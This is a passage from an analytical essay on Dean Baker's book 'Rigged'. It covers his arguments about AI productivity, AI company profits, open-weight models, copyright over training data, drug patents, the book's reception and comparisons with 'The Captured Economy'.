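Baker doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. In August 2026 he told Graham and Janis (2026) that US productivity growth had been very weak for three quarters, though he noted that quarterly figures are erratic. The highest credible estimate he had seen was that AI would add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, compared with about 1.5 points during the internet boom. The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was only 0.07 points. Forecasts that old are weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026, and a few weak quarters aren't conclusive. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that other economists are more worried. If a boom does come, *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026) proposes sharing the gains through stronger unions, a higher minimum wage and a working week of 36 hours or less. Baker points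 out that productivity grew about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment. But about a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions for much of that period, compared with just over 6 percent now.

### Bill Gates and the AI companies

Baker's favourite example of how law creates fortunes is Bill Gates. In a 2023 column, after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about lost jobs, Baker told readers to imagine that all Microsoft software was free and asked, "How rich is Bill Gates?" If AI increases inequality, he argued, the cause will be patents, copyrights and enforceable non-disclosure agreements, not AI itself. In *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, Baker adds that Gates would probably need a job today if people could copy Microsoft's programs without risking arrest. He was still making the argument in November 2026 and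 had added Larry Ellison of Oracle as a second example.

The thought experiment works for Microsoft because a customer who bought Windows or Word received a working copy and, without copyright, could have given copies to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they own or lease and charge for each use, so customers never receive a copy of the model. If Congress abolished copyright, people outside the companies still wouldn't have the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. It also isn't clear that copyright covers weights, because an automated process produces them and American courts require a human author.

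Patents probably don't explain much of the AI companies' income either. The Supreme Court had already narrowed software patents in *Alice*, and patents haven't stopped several companies from building rival models. New competitors are kept out mostly by secrecy and the cost of computing. In a study summarised in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra warn that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because training takes so much computing and data.

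Baker covers part of this by including non-disclosure agreements. If courts stopped enforcing them, an engineer could leave a company and publish its training methods. This would spread know-how, but a competitor would still need the computers, and taking the model's weights would still be theft.

Baker makes two other proposals in the *New York Times* column. One is to exclude AI from patent law, which would change little if patents matter little. The other is for the government to pay for AI research on condition that everything stays open. The resulting free models would compete with private ones, whether the private ones were protected by patents or by secrecy. This would be expensive because the government would have to pay for both researchers and data centres, and Baker says that even Meta and Alphabet have had to borrow to build theirs.

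Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that a little market power in AI may be a good thing, because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages innovation and the industry has been very innovative with only a few companies. Patents are usually defended the same way, but the AI industry seems to depend on them very little. If secrecy and a head start are enough to attract this much investment, AI is a good example for Baker's claim that most industries could manage with much weaker patents. But weakening patents would then do little to reduce AI fortunes.

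### Cheap models

By 2026 Baker was writing more about competition than about patents. In his May column he repeats that people would be unlikely to make big fortunes on AI without patents and copyrights, then sets that issue aside and argues that AI companies' profits depend on how far competition lowers prices. He compares them to makers of personal computers. PCs greatly raised productivity, but competition passed most of the benefit to customers. Dell, the largest American PC maker, was worth less than $140 billion, under a thirtieth of the value of the chip designer Nvidia.

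The comparison omits Microsoft. Computer makers competed away their profits, but most had to install Windows, and copyright stopped others from copying it. The big fortune in personal computers went to whoever owned the part customers couldn't get elsewhere, as Baker's own example of Bill Gates shows. In AI, that part may be the chip. Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion when Baker wrote, while investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each in July, according to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026).

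Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies can offer the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run. The best-known open-weight models are Chinese, such as Kimi, but Mistral, a French company, has released Large 4, and Amazon has released Ergo. In *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* (2026), Baker writes that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of American prices for comparable performance. He also reports that their share of world AI use rose from under 10 percent at the start of 2025 to over 60 percent in July 2026. That figure can't be a share of world use, because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

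Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, gives more detailed prices, which he got by asking Google's Gemini. Leading American models cost $10 to $40 per million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words), and top Chinese models cost $0.28 to $6. Baker concludes that high-quality AI is available for about 1 percent of the highest American price, but he is comparing the most expensive American models with lightweight ones. The most expensive Chinese models cost 15 percent as much as the most expensive American ones. The cheapest models from the two countries differ little in price, since OpenAI and Anthropic each sell a small model for 50 cents.

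Baker calculates that at 50 cents per million tokens, the companies would have to sell a billion billion tokens a year to bring in $500 billion. His arithmetic is right and gives good reason to doubt that cheap models alone can justify the companies' valuations. But he goes too far when he writes that almost no one has any use for the expensive ones. A business losing thousands of dollars to a software fault will gladly pay $40 for a better chance of fixing it. Baker has called himself "very much a non-expert on AI" (*Chinese AI Seems to Be Jumping Ahead*), and his case is stronger on prices than on what different models can do.

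Open-weight models support Baker's view that a technology need not make its developers rich. They lowered prices without any change in patent or copyright law, but this happened because their developers chose to release them, and those developers could stop. Most of the remaining price pays for chips and electricity, as with the $180,000 robot. Trade rules may now be the ones that matter most to Baker's argument. He opposes protecting American companies from Chinese AI for the same reason he opposes shielding doctors from foreign competition.

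In the *New York Times* column, he suggests making developers pay for any harm their AI causes, even when a customer has misused it. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Liability that strict could work against his aims by driving out the open-weight developers who keep prices down.

### Who pays for training data?

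AI companies also need other people's books, articles, music and pictures to train their models, and here they benefit from weak copyright. The main US legal dispute is over fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court cases to build a competing legal search tool. The digital rights group EFF criticised the decision, arguing that Ross's tool linked to court opinions, which nobody owns, and did not reproduce Thomson Reuters' own content.

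Two rulings in June 2025 went better for AI companies. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown harm to the market for their books, but he warned that training without permission would often be illegal. All three were trial-court decisions, which don't bind other judges.

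The federal government has since taken the AI companies' side. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the lawsuits against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and other publishers and authors. According to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), the department urged the court to reject broad theories of liability for training and argued that restrictions could slow science and weaken the economy. In 1998 Congress strengthened copyright to protect record companies and film studios from a new technology. Officials now want to loosen it for AI developers, which fits Baker's claim that the rules are a political choice. But in this case weaker copyright would help some of the richest companies in the country.

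Strong copyright could also help large AI companies by keeping out smaller competitors. Michael Carrier and Derek Slater argue that if developers need permission for everything they train on, only the richest will be able to afford it. Copyhype (2025), a blog that supports copyright, replies that they have misidentified the cause of concentration in AI. Both sides have a point. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, four years before the court ruled on fair use, while Anthropic's settlement came to less than 0.2 percent of the company's mid-2026 value. But even with free training data, a start-up would have had to pay for the computers it needed to compete with Anthropic.

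Artists who accepted money from Baker's $100 credit for creative work would give up copyright on their new work for several years. They would have an income that didn't depend on winning a lawsuit or negotiating with OpenAI. AI companies could train on this taxpayer-funded work without paying for it and keep the resulting models secret.

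## How did reviewers receive the book?

Reviewers in 2016 and 2017 read *Rigged* as a book about trade, Wall Street, executive pay and drug prices, and nearly all of them liked it. None of them wrote about robots or AI. Most reviewers wrote for left-wing websites and blogs. The book seems to have had no review in a major newspaper or an economics journal, although in *New Book by Dean Baker* (2016) the Union for Radical Political Economics, an association of left-wing economists, asked for a volunteer to review the book for its journal.

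The reviewers' praise is weak evidence that Baker's figures are right, because nobody with a motive to find mistakes seems to have checked them in print. None of the reviewers noticed, for example, that his estimates of the deadweight loss on drugs are about twice what his own assumptions imply.

The nine endorsements on Baker's website are advertising, not reviews. Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to Joe Biden, called the book "a powerful de-rigging manual", and Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, blamed inequality on unequal political influence. Katrina vanden Heuvel of *The Nation* and Jeffrey Madrick of the economics magazine *Challenge* also recommended it. The only endorser with a conservative career was Bruce Bartlett, who had worked for Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. But he wrote that conservatives had become "caricatures", so his support is weak evidence that Baker had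 persuaded the right.

Josh Hoxie of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reviewed the book in October 2016, the month it came out. In *Inequality By Design*, Hoxie (2016) praised Baker's plain style and his argument that trade agreements written for elites harm workers, but thought Baker neglected globalization's effect on the climate. Hoxie discussed patents in one paragraph, on medicines and medical devices.

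Reviewers were more willing to take up Baker's point that trade policy exposes factory workers to foreign competition but protects doctors from it. Most of them, including Hoxie, repeated the argument. The blogger Robert Vienneau admitted that it took him a while to see, then mentioned an acquaintance in upstate New York whose regular dentist is in Costa Rica.

### Is Baker for or against textbook economics?

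A reviewer for the Young Scholars Initiative, a network of young economists, read the book as proof that textbook economics doesn't describe the real world. The review drew mainly on the chapters about finance, unemployment and executive pay. The reviewer argued that pay doesn't follow productivity, citing the rise in chief executives' pay from 20 times that of their average worker in the 1960s to 276 times in 2015.

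But Baker relies on textbook economics for much of his argument. He compares patents to tariffs, and he opens the book by complaining that policymakers ignored the standard theory of trade, in which rich countries lend to poor ones. In chapter 8 he compares the market to the wheel, which people have used for terrible things but nobody wants to give up. The political scientist Henry Farrell described him more accurately in *Against Max Sawicky!* (2017) as a neoclassical economist who applies the theory honestly, even to well-paid professionals whom other economists tend to exempt.

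Vienneau (2017), in *Dean Baker's Rigged And Robert Reich's Saving Capitalism*, compared two books that both blame inequality on changes in the law. Reich writes more about contracts and bankruptcy, and Baker more about unemployment, professionals and the spread of American patent law abroad. Vienneau found Baker more analytical and generally better on the subjects he concentrates on, but thought Reich more consistent, because Baker agrees with Reich that no market exists without rules yet keeps comparing actual incomes with what a free market would pay.

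The inconsistency isn't serious for drugs, since the prices of Indian generics give a good idea of what drugs would cost without patents. Baker's comparison is less reliable for doctors, because he uses their pay in other wealthy countries, which have their own licensing rules.

### Who would change the rules?

The reviewer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, admired Baker's diagnosis but thought he didn't fully explain how anything would change. If the rich wrote the rules, they can presumably stop others from rewriting them. The review, *The American Way*, argues that reform would take a mass movement like Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign. It quotes Thomas Ferguson, research director of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, who expected reform to require an uprising at least as large as the one behind the New Deal, and splits within business. Vienneau similarly called both Baker's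 and Reich's proposals "too voluntaristic" but couldn't suggest an alternative.

Baker had tried to answer this objection in chapter 8, where he asks who would fight each reform and who might support it. He expects drug, entertainment and software companies to resist as hard as the banks. Makers of generic drugs would gain from weaker patents, and insurers from cheaper drugs. The big drug companies could earn money from research contracts, but Baker doubts they will be interested while patents remain so profitable. Tens of millions of workers also oppose larger budget deficits, even though they would benefit, because they think a government's finances work like a family's, he writes.

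Baker says that his reforms are unlikely to happen "anytime soon", so he suggests small steps that don't need Congress. A foundation could pay for clinical trials and let any manufacturer sell the drugs that worked. A state could let patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, have major surgery abroad and keep part of the savings. A city of 200,000 could give every adult a $50 credit to donate to artists who lived there for most of the year and gave up copyright for a time. Baker calculates that the credit would raise $7.5 million if three-quarters of the population took part, but he has counted children as adults, and the correct figure is nearer $6 million.

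Small experiments could show voters that the alternatives work, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to adopt those alternatives nationally. The most useful experiments are also the most threatening to industry. Hollywood could ignore one city's arts credit, but Baker himself predicts that drug companies will do everything they can to prevent public trials that might make patents look wasteful.

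Baker's best precedent is the defeat of SOPA and PIPA, two bills that would have made websites police copyright violations. Congress shelved them in 2012 after protests by internet users and large technology companies. That fight and the current dispute over AI training data are both the kind of split within business that Ferguson had in mind. But the protesters only stopped copyright from getting stronger, while Baker wants to replace it.

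Max Sawicky, an economist on the left, raised a related problem in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. *A Liberal-Libertarian Unholy Alliance* (Sawicky, 2017), his review of *The Captured Economy* by Brink Lindsey and Steven Teles, objected to the book's use of the competitive market as an ideal. Workers in such a market don't combine, so by that standard a union is as much a source of rent as a patent is. Sawicky didn't extend this criticism to Baker, whom he praised for starting with full employment and for favouring forms of social ownership.

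Baker's own reasoning has the same difficulty, though. In his counterfeiter argument, a union's higher wages can come at the expense of other workers. Farrell quotes a reply to this way of thinking from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that unions founded political parties and helped to create democracies, so a reform that weakens unions to make the labour market more efficient may leave the rich with even more political power, an effect that comparing incomes alone would miss.

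Baker (2017) replied in *Jacobin* a week after Sawicky's review with *Why Not Make the Rich Compete?* He called an attack on rents "the only plausible path forward for progressive politics" because it would force conservatives to defend government intervention that makes the rich richer. That is a good way to win an argument, but Baker didn't mention unions and, as in the book, relied on low unemployment to raise wages. His most striking proposal would need a willing state government, which would send a hepatitis C patient to India for three months with a relative and $10,000. This would still cost far less than buying Sovaldi at its US list price.

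Bruce Wilder, commenting on Farrell's post, argued that all businesses seek rent, since any return on money already sunk in a factory is by definition rent. He wanted governments to put rents to good use and stop treating them as an abuse. Baker's narrower definition of rent avoids part of this criticism because it excludes income that was necessary to get the factory built.

### Drug patents and their defenders

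Only one reviewer, Fran Quigley, concentrated on drug patents. Quigley, a law professor at Indiana University who campaigns for access to medicines, wrote *How We Fix This* (2017) for the *Health and Human Rights Journal*'s website. Quigley called Baker's case for publicly funded drug research the most accessible and compelling so far. For Quigley, the most important point was that governments already pay twice, first for early research and again when their health programmes buy the resulting drugs at patent prices.

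Quigley's review acknowledged that Baker's figures cover only the United States and that drug companies have great political influence. But Quigley treated it as "inarguable" that patents hold back innovation, a claim other economists dispute. Quigley also repeated Baker's highest estimate of the gain, more than $800 billion a year, which includes the inflated deadweight loss.

No defender of patents seems to have reviewed *Rigged*. The closest thing to a hostile review is *Dean Baker at Middlebury Institute of International Studies*, a post on the free-market website Econlib about a talk Baker gave in California in 2019. In it, the economist David Henderson, who agreed with Baker about admitting more foreign doctors, asked why anyone should trust the government to choose the right research and the right people to do it.

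Alan Goldhammer, a reader who had corresponded with Baker for years, argued that a drug company quickly abandons a drug when mid-stage trials disappoint because it is risking its own money. He argued that the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, would have no such incentive, and he expected Congress to interfere in the choice of which diseases to research.

Baker's plan answers Henderson better than it answers Goldhammer, because private contractors would choose the research, but they could keep a failing project going for years. In chapter 8 Baker suggests testing the two systems against each other. The government now gives companies six more months of patent protection for testing a drug on children. It could pay for some of those tests itself and see which method costs less. This is Baker's best reply, because it would produce evidence that neither side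 has.

He also argues that patents corrupt research. In *Drugs are Cheap if Patents Don't Make Them Expensive*, he writes that a company selling a $5 drug for $500 has an enormous incentive to lie about its safety and effectiveness, and cites opioid makers as an example. According to Henderson, Baker said at the talk that if patents were gone he would accept repealing the rule that companies must prove a new drug works. That concession goes too far, because honest researchers can also be wrong about a drug, and doctors would still need trials to find out.

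Some libertarians think Baker isn't hostile enough to patents. C4SIF criticizes him for not opposing them on principle and for wanting taxpayers to fund their replacements. Abolishing patents without replacing them would be the simplest free-market policy, but somebody would still have to pay for drug trials.

### "The Captured Economy"

Lindsey, formerly of the libertarian Cato Institute, and Teles, a political scientist with broadly progressive views, published *The Captured Economy* in 2017. Like Baker, they argue that financial regulation, patents and copyrights, and professional licensing send income upward. They add restrictions on building homes to this list, but leave out unemployment and chief executives' pay. Baker called their perspective "broadly similar to mine" and said that Lindsey and Teles both favour a tax on financial transactions and looser monetary policy, though their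 book includes neither policy.

Their proposals on patents and copyrights are close to his in spirit. According to Reason's *Getting Crony Capitalism Half Right*, they would keep intellectual property out of future trade agreements and suggest limiting copyright to a ban on selling full copies, which would apparently make private sharing legal. They also consider ending one court's exclusive role in patent cases. (*Reason* names the D.C. Circuit, but it must mean the Federal Circuit.)

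The case against strong patents doesn't depend on left-wing politics. But Lindsey and Teles don't provide independent support for it, since Sawicky notes that they acknowledge a debt to Baker.

They focus more than Baker on how industries get rules written in their favour. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's debate site, they explain that a licensing law brings large benefits to a small profession and spreads the cost over everyone else, so only the profession has much reason to lobby. They want to double the staff of congressional committees and triple the salary budget, so that lawmakers depend less on lobbyists for information. The law professor Ilya Somin replies that lawmakers can already find plenty of good research on licensing and often care more about re-election, and he would shrink the government instead. His criticism also applies to Baker, who hopes that publicising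 the cost of patents will help change them.

The two books differ most on whether rent-seeking can be measured. Lindsey and Teles told Good Authority, a political science site, that there is "no plausible quantitative measure of rent-seeking". Baker's mistakes about drugs support their caution, but without rough estimates like his, it would be hard to know that drug patents cost the public far more than music copyrights do.

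In *The Real Takers*, a review of *The Captured Economy*, Crabtree points out that surgeons, dentists and lawyers already had licences in the 1950s, when incomes were more equal. This is a difficulty for both that book and *Rigged*. Baker has a partial answer, which is that factory workers have since lost their own protection.

### Later use

Apart from *The Captured Economy*, it is hard to find later work that clearly owes much to *Rigged*. Representative Rashida Tlaib's Medicines for the People Act resembles Baker's drug proposal. The bill would create an institute within the National Institutes of Health to develop drugs from basic research through approval, and the institute could then allow their sale at free-market prices. Baker supports the bill as a starting point for debate but claims no credit for it. He and others had been proposing public drug research for years before the book.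 He didn't expect the bill to pass and doubted its chances would be much better even under a Democratic Congress.

Goldhammer's objection also applies more strongly to the bill than to the book's plan. Baker would mostly pay private companies to do the research, whereas Tlaib would make a government institute responsible for every stage, including deciding when to give up on a drug.
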